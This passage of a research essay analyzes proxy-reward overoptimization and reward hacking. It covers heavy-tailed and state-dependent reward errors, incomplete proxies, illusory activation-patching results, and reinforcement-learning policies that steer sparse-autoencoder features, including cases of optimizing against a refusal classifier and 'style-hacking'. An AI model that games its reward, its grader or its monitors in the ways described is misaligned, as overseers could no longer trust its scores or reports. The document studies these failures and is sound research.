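Heavy-tailed errors have no such limit. Suppose that, with the $t^{-3}$ error, a policy produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its responses, up from one in a billion. Its average error rises by about 15, but $K$ is only about 0.15. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses, the average rises by the same amount and $K$ falls to about 0.0003. A normal error with a standard deviation of 1 could average at most 0.55 at the first value of $K$ and 0.024 at the second.

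This proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. A policy would first have to discover responses with enormous errors. Kwa and colleagues searched for such responses in two open reward models, using random text, ordinary model output and an automated search for high-scoring text. The rewards appeared mostly light-tailed. If a policy used the best text from the automated search 1% of the time, its $K$ would be about 13 and its average reward would rise by only a few hundredths.

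They did not test SAE features or probes. A probe whose output lies between 0 and 1 can't give one response an enormous reward, so it avoids this particular failure. A raw feature value has no built-in maximum, so it lacks this protection.

Light tails aren't enough if the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which $V$ is standard normal and the score is exact whenever $V$ is below −1 or above 1. Between those values, the score has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. The error is unbiased at every value of $V$, but very high scores come almost entirely from responses with $V$ between −1 and 1, since only those have any error. However high the score, the expected true value doesn't rise much above 1. (They give its limit as 0, but it works out to 1. Selecting harder stops helping in either case.) They suspect that dependence of this kind explains why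 Gao and colleagues saw performance fall even though open reward models look light-tailed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which one occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this approach to errors that are not independent of the goal.

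### Moving to where the errors are

Selection only picks from a fixed set of options. A policy trained by reinforcement learning also influences which states it reaches, so it can make rare errors common.

Suppose researchers test a feature whose reading is 1 too high in 1% of the test states and exact in the rest. The average error in their test is 0.01, but it rises to 1 under a policy that spends all its time in the states where the reading is too high.

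The bound $k\varepsilon$ on the error of a feature description also applies here. Now $k$ is the largest value of the density ratio $p(s)/p_0(s)$, where $p(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ under the policy and $p_0(s)$ is its probability in the test. With $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 1, and the error under the policy reaches it.

That policy has not moved very far by the usual measure. Its $K$ is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, less than the 5.9 of best-of-n with 1,000 samples. Finding the faulty states is also easy, since 1,000 random states would include about ten of them. An error that occurs in one state in a billion is much harder to find by sampling, unless the reward rises gradually as the policy approaches it.

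Small changes also compound over many steps. If a policy makes each action at most 1.1 times as likely as before, a sequence of 50 actions can become up to $1.1^{50} \approx 117$ times as likely. A policy that steers a language model at every token makes hundreds of choices in an answer, so we may learn little about whole answers by testing single steps.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple case in which a policy stays in a state that a proxy reward overvalues. The agent can work toward a goal with a large reward, but each attempt commits it to a very long time in a state with no reward. An intermediate state on the way to the goal has a true reward of −1, but the proxy gives it a positive reward, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Staying in the intermediate state then earns more proxy reward per step than repeatedly pursuing the goal, so the best policy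 under the proxy never leaves. Its true reward is −1 per step, which is worse than doing nothing. A feature that detects progress toward a result could create the same problem if training rewarded the feature at every step.

### What the reward leaves out

Even an exact measurement can be a bad target if it covers only some of the things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this problem in a model where the world has $L$ attributes and people want more of each. The designer gives the agent a proxy that depends on only some of them. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which states $s$ are possible, so the agent must eventually give up some of one attribute to get more of another.

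One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, with a utility of 16, and optimizes a proxy that is the sum of the first two attributes. As it shifts resources toward them, it passes through $(5, 5, 5, 5)$, where utility reaches its maximum of 20. Shifting more resources still increases the proxy, so the system continues to about $(7.07, 7.07, 0, 0)$. The proxy has then risen from 2 to 14.1, but utility has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value of 16.

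Their main theorem states when the loss has no limit. Let $U(s)$ be people's utility, continuous and increasing in every attribute. The condition is that the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge c\}$$

is compact (closed and bounded) for every level $c$. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This condition holds if and only if the following is true for every $c$, every continuous increasing proxy that omits an attribute, and every omitted attribute. If the minimum possible value of that attribute is low enough, optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to $c$ or below. No choice of proxy attributes or optimization method avoids this, as long as the proxy stays fixed and the agent optimizes it fully.

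A dictionary of features can meet these conditions when training uses a few of its features as the reward. Such a reward will almost always omit something people want, either because the SAE has no feature for it or because nobody included the feature. There is also a trade-off inside the network, because many language models rescale the activation before each block of computation, which keeps the total size of the signal roughly fixed. The limit applies to a sum of squares, as in the recommendation example. If a program adds a perpendicular vector as long as the original activation, rescaling shrinks the original to about 71% of its former size. A vector three times as long as the original shrinks it to about 32%.

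Other conditions of the theorem fit less well. People don't want ever more of most features, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", so the theorem's attributes have to be qualities like accuracy and fluency, which features would measure. The omitted quality must also be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains. It probably could in the preference training by Ferrao and colleagues, where accuracy on math problems dropped to zero, although they did not test the theorem.

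An accurate reward for the final outcome doesn't meet the conditions, because it omits nothing that people want, even if the feature dictionary does.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe when an incomplete proxy helps. If the agent can hold every omitted attribute constant, and the proxy matches people's preferences over the included attributes, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. An agent that doesn't waste resources also improves matters at first if the proxy includes the attributes people currently care about most, so designers can update the proxy as priorities change. Steering doesn't automatically hold omitted attributes constant. Adding a feature's direction leaves the reconstruction error unchanged at that layer, but rescaling and later computation can still change the error's effect.

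### Dormant pathways

A proxy can also correlate closely with the goal without affecting it, so intervening on the proxy may not change the goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) calls this *causal Goodhart*. One example is the probe that predicted correct answers but could not be used to produce them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that searching for a direction that changes the output can make such a proxy look causal.

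Their work concerns *activation patching*, which copies part of an activation from one run of a model into another. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the activations for two inputs that differ in one concept. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 replaces $x_B$ with

$$x_B' = x_B + \big(v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B\big)\,v$$

If the output changes as though the concept had changed, researchers may conclude that the model uses $v$ to represent the concept.

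Now take two perpendicular directions of length 1. The reading along $u$ differs between the two inputs by $\Delta$, but later layers ignore it. Later layers do respond to $w$, but its reading is the same for both inputs. Patching along $u$ changes something the model ignores, and patching along $w$ copies no difference at all. A search for the direction with the largest effect can instead return their combination

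$$v = \frac{u + w}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The reading along $v$ differs by $\Delta/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = \frac{\Delta}{2}\,u + \frac{\Delta}{2}\,w$$

The first term still has no effect on later layers, but the second does. The patch writes half of the difference in $u$ into $w$, a pathway that is dormant when the model runs normally. Makelov and colleagues proved that equal weights on $u$ and $w$ maximize this effect.

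They illustrate it with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. Its hidden values are $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$ and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. Since $h_1$ doesn't affect the output and $h_2$ is zero for every input, the output normally comes entirely from $h_3$. Suppose the input is 1 and a program patches in the value from an input of 5 along the sum of the $h_1$ and $h_2$ directions. The hidden values become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input were 5, although $h_3$ is still 1.

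To look for this in a real model, they gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone, so the correct next word is "Mary". The concept they looked for was which of the two names came first. Using distributed alignment search (DAS), they found one direction for it in the model's *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They found another inside the MLP of layer 8, a block that earlier work had judged unimportant for this task. That block computes 3,072 hidden values but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on later layers.

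The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100%, the average preference is gone, and above that the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

| Patch | Inside the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the part that later layers ignore, as expected from a dormant pathway. No direction in the residual stream is ignored by everything downstream, so there Makelov and colleagues removed the part ignored by three attention heads that matter for the task, and the effect barely changed. They also found an effective direction inside the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require the MLP to have learned anything about names.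 In a larger model, patches that changed a stored fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, failed in the same way without the ignored part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped develop DAS, objected both to the test and to calling the result an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test to $h_3$, which both sides agree carries the signal in the copying network. The output depends on $2h_2 + h_3$, so the $h_3$ direction also has a part that cancels out, and removing that part shrinks the effect of the patch by 80%. With an input of 1 and a patch from an input of 5, the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5. Because the test flags the correct direction, it can't reliably prove that a result is an illusion.

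Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own experiments, a direction in the residual stream gave the intended answer about 70% of the time. They also object that each direction in the experiment on facts was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it might not work for any others. Makelov and colleagues argue that a partial effect still matters, because several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, and three effects of that size together would change it.

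The objection to the test is sound, and Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction between the directions in the copying network is artificial. Changing the coordinates of the network's hidden values swaps the directions' roles. Their case in GPT-2 is better supported because it also relies on two results that don't depend on how one divides up a direction: the failure of the whole-activation patch and the success with random weights.

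The two sides largely agree that an intervention can produce the intended output through a route the model doesn't normally use, and for control this matters more than the choice of name. So testing only the output doesn't establish that the direction's label explains the result, or that the same intervention will work on other inputs.

A policy that steers with SAE features has less freedom than DAS, because it must use directions already in the dictionary. An SAE is also unlikely to learn a feature for $w$, because the activations it trains on never vary along $w$. But a policy that changes dozens of features at once can combine their small overlaps with $w$ into a large change along $w$. Steering doesn't need $u$, since it adds a vector directly instead of copying a difference. The part of a direction along $u$ matters for the label, because it makes the direction's reading track the concept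 while the part along $w$ changes the output.

### When exploitation should not occur

If the reward measures exactly what people want, there is no error for selection or a change of states to exploit, although the policy's log can still be misleading. But checks on outcomes are often imperfect. For example, a program that compares only final answers will give full marks to a lucky guess.

Weak search also reduces the problem, but it finds less valuable responses. In the normal example, choosing the best of four responses instead of the best of 1,000 lowers the average error in the winning score from 2.29 to 0.73, and the true value falls by the same amount. When large errors are rare, though, weak search can usually avoid them while keeping some of the benefit. If 1% of responses have a large error, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include some, while a sample of four will include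 one only about 4% of the time.

How much search is worthwhile depends on the data behind the proxy. Aouad and colleagues proved that, in a model with normally distributed rewards, the expected improvement over the original policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, $M$ the number of preference comparisons and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original policy can't raise this limit and risks overoptimization. With $p = 1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the data limit by only about a quarter. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, the predicted form fitted the results closely.

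Errors do much less damage when they follow no pattern that a policy can learn. Suppose the correct reward $r$ is 0 or 1, and the grader reverses it at random with probability $q$ each time. The average reward is then

$$(1-q)\,r + q\,(1-r) = q + (1-2q)\,r$$

As long as $q$ is below one half, good responses still earn more on average than bad ones, and the best policy stays the same. Aouad and colleagues likewise found that independent noise in preference labels left the form of their law unchanged. In the opening example, by contrast, each response kept the same error, so the program could select for it. In experiments from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), simulated monitors with random errors did better in training than real monitors of similar accuracy. The known errors of features tend to have patterns.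 An absorbed feature misses the same words every time, and two overlapping directions overlap by the same amount on every input.

Finally, a policy has fewer chances to exploit errors if it stays near the data on which researchers tested the features. The bounds above quantify this, using the density ratio for any error and $K$ for normal errors. But they apply only to the quantity that someone limits. A policy that steers activations can produce text that the original model might well have written, even if no input would produce those activations. The density ratio for those activations has no upper limit, so ordinary text doesn't guarantee that the features still mean what their labels suggest.

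## What happens when a trained policy picks the features to amplify?

The first experiments with such policies used small language models and features from public SAEs. Training usually raised the score it optimized, but simpler interventions reproduced much of the gain. The labels of the chosen features often had little to do with how the output improved.

### How Control Reinforcement Learning works

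Cho and colleagues call their method Control Reinforcement Learning (CRL). Let $x_t$ be the activation at the steered layer just before the model produces token $t$. A two-layer policy network turns $x_t$ into a score $\mu_i$ for each feature $i$, and the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\mu_i}}{\sum_j e^{\mu_j}}$$

During training, the policy samples one feature according to these probabilities, so training continues to cover different features. In tests, it selects the feature with the highest score. The chosen feature is then used to steer the model at the same strength for every token. Cho and colleagues set this strength from the average size of activations on training examples that the model answered correctly.

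A second network, the critic, estimates the reward $V(x_t)$ to expect from the current state. If the answer earns a reward $r$, the *advantage* $A_t = r - V(x_t)$ measures how much better the result was than expected. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to increase the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A_t\big)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the probability of the chosen feature under the updated policy divided by its probability when the program chose it, and clip keeps that ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the answer was correct, so $r = 1$, and the critic predicted 0.6. The advantage is 0.4, so the update makes the chosen feature more likely. Once its probability has risen by 20%, raising it further in that update doesn't increase the objective. This limits how much one batch can change the policy.

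The reward for a math problem depends only on the final answer, so every choice in a solution hundreds of tokens long receives the same reward, whether or not it affected the result.

Policies trained this way can settle on a handful of features. To prevent this, Cho and colleagues use *adaptive feature masking*. At the start of each answer, the policy may choose only from a small set, such as features that are often active. The set then grows to include any feature that becomes active on its own while the model writes.

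The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three runs. Each task had its own policy, which acted at the layer that worked best on separate validation data.

| Task | What the score counts | Unsteered (%) | CRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Correct answers to four-option exam questions | 52.06 | 55.37 |
| MMLU-Pro | Correct answers to harder exam questions | 30.30 | 30.49 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Unbiased answers when the text doesn't settle the question | 60.17 | 65.86 |
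| BBQ, disambiguated | Unbiased answers when the text does settle it | 84.38 | 84.85 |
| SimpleQA | Correct short factual answers | 3.78 | 4.00 |
| GSM8K | Correct answers to school math problems | 54.62 | 55.65 |
| HarmBench | Refusals of harmful requests | 41.46 | 49.12 |
| XSTest | Answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | 86.35 | 87.62 |

Only three of the eight gains exceed 1.3 points. Most tasks also improved slightly on Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model. On that model, HarmBench rose from 0.71% to 6.07%, but XSTest fell by 1.9 points.

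### Gains that simpler rules reproduce

The gain on MMLU came mostly from answer format. Without steering, the model often produced an asterisk or blank space instead of A, B, C or D, and the grader marked these answers wrong. Cho and colleagues ran a control that restricted the model's output to the four letters, which alone raised accuracy from 51.5% to 55.19%. CRL reached 55.55% in a comparable run. The restriction reproduced about nine tenths of the improvement, and the remaining 0.36 points come from a single run.

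This explanation is consistent with where the MMLU policy acted. The policy made only one choice per question, at layer 24 of 26, where little computation remains before the output. Amplifying a feature that late can easily make a letter more likely than an asterisk, but it is much less likely to change what the model works out about the question.

Cho and colleagues tested other ways of choosing features on HarmBench and ambiguous BBQ:

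| How the program chose a feature | BBQ, ambiguous (%) | HarmBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.17 | 41.46 |
| At random | 58.36 | 45.35 |
| At random, with masking | 60.16 | 46.96 |
| Always the most active feature | 59.94 | 48.03 |
| CRL without masking | 62.55 | 48.67 |
| CRL with masking | 65.86 | 49.12 |

On HarmBench, always amplifying the most active feature gave 86% of CRL's gain with no training. Amplifying random features raised the refusal rate by almost four points, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way. The effect may also be noise, since the unsteered score had a standard deviation of 9 points across the three runs, more than the whole gain. CRL's lead over the most active feature, 1.09 points, is smaller than its own standard deviation of 1.59.

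Another weakness of the HarmBench reward is that the same small classifier, which decided whether each response was a refusal, supplied both the training reward and the test score. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the gain partly reflects optimization against this classifier, but they point out that random features, chosen without the reward, gained far less than CRL. However, picking the most active feature doesn't use the reward either, and it came within about a point of CRL. If that control is reliable, little of CRL's gain can come from fooling the classifier or from learned selection.

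Learned selection did help on ambiguous BBQ, where none of the untrained rules beat the unsteered model. This is the best evidence that the CRL policy learned something useful about which features to amplify, but it's less clear what it learned. The ambiguous questions never give enough information to answer them, so the right answer is always "can't tell". A policy could raise the score by making the model give that answer more readily, without changing how it treats the social groups in the question. Testing the same policy on the disambiguated questions would expose this, because "can't tell" is wrong there. Cho and colleagues trained a separate policy for each kind of question and did not report testing either policy on the other kind.

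Some policies were also tested on tasks other than their own. The BBQ policy raised MMLU accuracy by 1.49 points, nearly half as much as MMLU's own policy did. Most of the MMLU policy's gain came from format, so the BBQ policy may also have learned to produce valid answer letters. The MMLU policy lowered GSM8K accuracy to 31.01%, while the GSM8K policy raised MMLU accuracy by only 0.18 points.

Cho and colleagues argue that this asymmetry counts against shortcuts tied to one dataset, because such shortcuts should hurt performance in both directions. But a format shortcut would produce the same asymmetry. A constant push toward a single-letter answer would disrupt a long written solution, while a push that suits written solutions might barely affect a choice among four letters.

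Some baselines in these transfer tests are also hard to reconcile with the main results. The reported loss on GSM8K is 10.31 points, which implies an unsteered score of 41.3%, but the same model scores 54.62% without steering in the main results. Measured from that score, the loss would be 23.6 points. Cho and colleagues describe the baseline as the model without steering at the layer used for the original task, but the choice of layer doesn't affect an unsteered model's answers. They also report that the HarmBench policy gains 1.27 points on XSTest, but its score of 86.35% is the same as the unsteered score in the main results.

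### What the intervention log explains

The log records which feature the policy picked at each token, but not why it was picked. The policy and critic that made the choice have 84 million parameters of their own.

On HarmBench, the policy concentrated on few features. The entropy of its choices was 2.94, compared with 6.70 on GSM8K. This entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is now the share of picks that went to feature $i$. With natural logarithms, these values are equivalent to using about 19 features equally often on HarmBench and about 800 on GSM8K.

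Feature labels were poor predictors of whether steering corrected or spoiled answers on GSM8K. Cho and colleagues report that a feature labeled as mathematical operations and expressions appeared in 19 answers that steering corrected and 9 that it spoiled, but one labeled as mathematical expressions or equations appeared in 1 corrected answer and 10 spoiled ones. A feature for the word "vice" appeared in 11 corrected answers and 4 spoiled ones.

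These counts are weak evidence about any single feature. Each answer contains hundreds of interventions, and the count includes every feature the policy used. Among hundreds of features, a few could have a record of 1 to 10 by luck.

Cho and colleagues' branch analysis gives better evidence. They trained separate GSM8K policies at layers 10 and 20, then looked for points where the two runs diverged after producing identical text. In one problem, someone travels at 3 miles per hour for 2 hours. Amplifying a layer-10 feature labeled "emotional relationships" led the model to multiply and get 6. Amplifying a layer-20 feature labeled "claims and benefits" led it to divide and get 1.5. Because the earlier text was the same, the intervention changed the answer.

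The label still doesn't explain anything about the arithmetic, as Cho and colleagues say. The model may have been about equally likely to multiply or divide, in which case amplifying many other features could also have changed the result. Amplifying a few random features at the same token would have tested this. None of the eight published cases, three from layer 10 and five from layer 20, includes this control.

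Attribution also limits how strongly the method can steer. Steering at many layers reached 87.14% on HarmBench, compared with 49.12% at one layer. Cho and colleagues kept the single-layer version as their main method because it logs a single feature per token.

### Optimizing features for human preferences

Ferrao and colleagues let their policy change many features at once and trained it on preferences instead of correct answers. Their method, Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), passes the activation $x$ through a one-layer network called an *adapter*. The adapter computes a number $z_i$ for each feature and shrinks it toward zero:

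$$v_i = \mathrm{sign}(z_i)\,\max(|z_i| - \tau_i,\ 0)$$

With a threshold $\tau_i$ of 0.5, for example, the numbers 2, −0.3 and −1.2 become 1.5, 0 and −0.7. The first feature goes up, the second stays as it was and the third goes down. Training learns the thresholds, and a penalty on the size of $v$ keeps most entries at zero. If $f$ is the SAE's original code, the steered activation is

$$x' = x + W_{\mathrm{dec}}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(f + v) - f\big)$$

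This keeps the reconstruction error in the activation, and the ReLU prevents suppression from taking a feature below zero.

An earlier adapter that could only amplify features changed about 930 at a time. The current one changes an average of 95 in Gemma 2 2B and 58 in Gemma 2 9B. Ferrao and colleagues also replaced the SAE for the 2B model after discovering that Neuronpedia, a public site for feature labels, had no labels for the first one. Until then, the action space was meant to be interpretable but consisted of unlabeled features.

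Despite the method's name, training involves no trial and error. It uses SimPO, an algorithm that learns from fixed pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Let $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ be the average log-probability per token that the steered model gives to the preferred and the rejected response. With the settings used here, the loss for a pair is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,5 - 10(\ell_w - \ell_l)}\big)$$

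SimPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. If both averages are −1, the loss is about 5.0. If the preferred response falls to −3.0 and the rejected one to −3.3, the loss improves to 2.1, even though the preferred response becomes about seven times less likely per token. SimPO has no penalty for moving away from the original model, and it never evaluates text that the steered model writes.

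The next table compares FSRL with the original models and with ordinary fine-tuning on the same objective. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares responses with those of a reference model, and the table gives the percentage of wins. The rows marked "no style" come from adapters that could not use features classified as stylistic.

| Model | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Preference loss |
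|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, original | 30.11 | 55.77 | 53.45 | 8.48 | 6.99 |
| 2B, fine-tuned | 50.28 | 61.35 | 4.40 | – | 2.19 |
| 2B, FSRL | 41.95 | 56.10 | 7.05 | 0.98 | 2.58 |
| 2B, FSRL, no style | 42.34 | 60.13 | 1.97 | 2.93 | 3.90 |
| 9B, original | 33.86 | 61.02 | 75.73 | 34.71 | 6.09 |
| 9B, fine-tuned | 58.24 | 59.40 | 77.78 | – | 2.74 |
| 9B, FSRL | 43.69 | 62.08 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 2.46 |
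| 9B, FSRL, no style | 40.49 | 62.80 | 18.57 | 5.57 | 2.62 |

The 9B adapter overoptimized its proxy, the preference loss. It lowered the loss further than fine-tuning did, but its responses became nearly unreadable and almost never won a comparison. In published samples from steered models, words run together without spaces ("Here'sanextensivelist"), bold markers pile up, and stretches of other languages appear.

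It is harder to tell how much the SAE features contributed to the damage. Fine-tuning the 2B model without an SAE hurt its math even more than FSRL did, so the objective alone can cause this damage. The fine-tuned 9B model kept its math skills, but SimPO's developers trained it separately. An earlier two-way adapter for the 2B model had almost the same preference loss as the current one, 2.60, but scored 44.05% on GSM8K instead of 7.05%. It used a different SAE and let steered features go below zero. Two policies can therefore have nearly the same preference loss but differ greatly in a skill that the loss doesn't measure.

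MMLU scores appear to improve with steering, but the unsteered scores are suspiciously low. Guessing would give 25%, and the unsteered 9B model scored only 33.86%. Cho and colleagues measured 52% for the same 2B model that scores 30% here. The test setup may therefore have lowered the unsteered scores. If so, the gains of 10 to 12 points may partly reflect a better fit to that setup rather than more knowledge.

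### Did the adapter optimize style?

Ferrao and colleagues conclude that their adapters use presentation as a substitute for quality, which they call "style-hacking". To reach this conclusion, they had a language model classify every feature by its label in two ways. *Style features* concern punctuation, formatting or document structure, while *alignment features* concern abstract matters such as honesty, ethics and safety.

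In the 9B model, steering raised the share of active features related to style from about 12% to 42% and reduced the share related to alignment from 19% to 9%. In the 2B model, the style share rose from 19% to 50% and the alignment share fell from 23% to 13%.

A change in share doesn't show that the features mattered to the loss, so Ferrao and colleagues switched off parts of the trained adapter. In the 2B model, removing its changes to alignment features raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.63, while removing its changes to style features raised it to 5.12. In the 9B model, the same removals raised the loss from 2.46 to 2.67 and 3.21, respectively. With both categories off, the 9B loss was 4.10, compared with 6.09 originally, so more than half of the improvement remained without either category.

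The classification is also less reliable than the size of these effects suggests. One of the researchers labeled 300 features by hand for each category and model, and compared these labels with the language model's using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For alignment features in the 2B model, the coefficient was 0.448, and the researcher disagreed with nearly half of the language model's assignments to this category. Agreement on style features was good in the 2B model, at 0.764, but only 0.461 in the 9B model, where the language model recognized just 23 of the 67 style features that the researcher found in the sample.

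Those missed features make the "no style" experiment harder to interpret. When Ferrao and colleagues trained a 9B adapter without access to the style features, its loss was 2.62, compared with 2.46 for the original adapter. Removing the same features after training had raised the loss to 3.21, so retraining reversed most of that increase. The new policy may have lowered the loss without relying on style, or it may just as easily have used the two thirds of style features that the classifier had missed. Either way, blocking features by their labels did little to stop the optimizer from lowering the loss, although the responses improved somewhat.

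The labels of the amplified features give little evidence that the policy picks features for their meaning. In the 9B model, the features amplified most on average had labels about French instructions, medical statistics, software licensing and account verification. On three sample prompts, about Broadway actors, the names of US states and music of the 1920s, the smaller model's adapter amplified the same top features. The strongest was for legal terminology and another was for mathematical notation, but the responses contained no legal language or equations. The adapter did respond to context in other ways, since the best fixed steering vector lowered the loss only to 5.39.

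The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than style-hacking. Directions labeled as related to formatting account for much of the separation between preferred and rejected responses, especially in the 2B model. If the preferred responses in the data contain more formatting, raising the probability of formatting would lower the loss. This doesn't show that the adapter learned to write in a style people like, and the unreadable samples make that unlikely.

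It is also unclear whether ordinary preference training works the same way. Ferrao and colleagues present FSRL as a transparent way to observe such training, but the 9B model lost all its math ability with the adapter and none with fine-tuning. A policy restricted to one layer and one dictionary may reach the same objective differently.

### Steering vectors trained without a dictionary

A policy can raise its reward in an unexpected way even without SAE features. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors directly, rewarding correct answers to math problems. The vector starts at zero and is added to the activation at every token, while the rest of the model stays fixed. The vector isn't restricted to dictionary features, so it has no label, and the researchers have to work out what it does.

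With random sampling, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% on six math benchmarks. Training one vector per layer raised this to 42.9%, close to the 43.8% from full fine-tuning. Training a single vector at the last layer raised it to 29.4%.

That last-layer vector mostly changed the first word of the answer. No later layer processes it, so it can only raise or lower the scores of output tokens. Sinii and colleagues compared it with the direction for each token and found that "To" was the closest match. Across 1,000 prompts, the largest increase in token probability was for "To" at the start of the answer. When they removed the vector and put "To" at the end of the prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector.

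An answer that begins with "To" probably opens with a phrase like "To solve this problem" and then gives the steps. The model could already work through the steps, and the vector made it more likely to start doing so. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was smaller.

The vector one layer earlier acted in a different way. To trace its route, Sinii and colleagues inserted it at separate points of the final block, which consists of attention followed by an MLP. Attention heads combine information from several tokens, using weights $a_j$ that add up to 1. If a program adds the same vector $s$ to every token's input $u_j$ to the head's value projection $W_V$, the head produces

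$$\sum_j a_j (u_j + s)\,W_V = \sum_j a_j u_j W_V + s\,W_V$$

The extra term $s\,W_V$ doesn't depend on the attention weights, so it works like a constant added after attention. In Qwen, inserting the vector into a single head's value projection recovered its full effect. Changing the heads' attention patterns made little difference. A vector trained directly at the point after attention worked just as well.

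So the second-to-last vector acts mainly through the MLP and the output scores. Besides "To", it promoted words such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and markers that begin Python comments. Sinii and colleagues suggest that these changes discourage the model from finishing too early and encourage it to reason in code.

These experiments show how misleading a feature's name could be, although they don't involve feature gaps, because nobody had named the vectors. Someone who saw only the rise in math scores might call the last-layer vector a reasoning feature, even though most of its benefit came from one opening word. An SAE feature that happened to promote "To" could produce the same gain, and a log like CRL's would record it under whatever label its top examples had suggested.

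The same vector can also have different effects in closely related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B improved the instruction-tuned version 94% as much as that version's own vectors did. But vectors trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse, by about a third as much as its own vectors improved it. A description that fits a direction in one model may therefore not fit it in another, even one with the same architecture.

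### What would count as exploiting a feature gap?

An improvement that doesn't match a feature's label shows a gap between the label and the effect of steering, but not necessarily that the policy favors features with such gaps. If labels predict the effects of steering poorly throughout a dictionary, even a policy that ignored labels would often pick such features. Let $q$ be the share of features whose labels give a wrong prediction, and $q_\pi$ the same share among the policy's choices, counting each feature as often as the policy picks it. Exploitation in the stronger sense requires $q_\pi > q$. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Ferrao and colleagues measured these two quantities.

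Wang and colleagues found that interpretability stopped predicting steering once they had selected features for their effect on the output. This is some reason to expect a small difference, but they compared whole SAEs, and they selected features with a simple test instead of a trained policy.

It is also unknown whether the policies needed SAE features at all. CRL's random control picks features from the same dictionary without training. A more informative control would train the same policy on a dictionary of random directions of equal length. If it did as well, the content of the features would have contributed nothing to the gain, and their labels would be irrelevant. *AxBench* found that simpler methods steered better than unfiltered SAE features, which is a reason to suspect that the policies didn't need them.

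Both methods leave the reconstruction error in place, which avoids the damage of replacing the activation with an imperfect copy. But both policies also have access to that error when selecting features, so a separate test should give them only the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ to show whether their choices depend on the error.

When Cho and colleagues let CRL's steering strength vary from token to token instead of keeping it fixed, GSM8K accuracy fell from 55.65% to between 40% and 42%. They infer that the policy had learned to choose features that work at one particular strength. If so, a label that names a concept without a strength leaves out part of why the choice worked. However, the lower scores are close to the 41.3% that the transfer test implies for the unsteered model, so the drop may come from a different test setup. On MMLU, raising the fixed strength from 10 to 100 changed accuracy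 by only about three points.

For now, FSRL's objective is enough to explain the damage, because it rewards a difference between two likelihoods without evaluating the text the model goes on to write. CRL rewards correct answers, which is much sounder, but its gains are small. Neither form of training favors features whose labels match their effects, because the reward is the same whether a label is right or wrong.

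## What happens when features serve as the reward?

Rewards based on a model's internal features have had mixed results. Training a small language model with a probe for correct answers as the reward made it much worse at arithmetic, while training a larger one with probes for factual errors reduced its false claims. In a robot experiment that involved no training, choosing movements by their SAE features worked no better than choosing them at random. None of these experiments trained a policy to maximize labeled SAE features, so they don't show what effect that would have.

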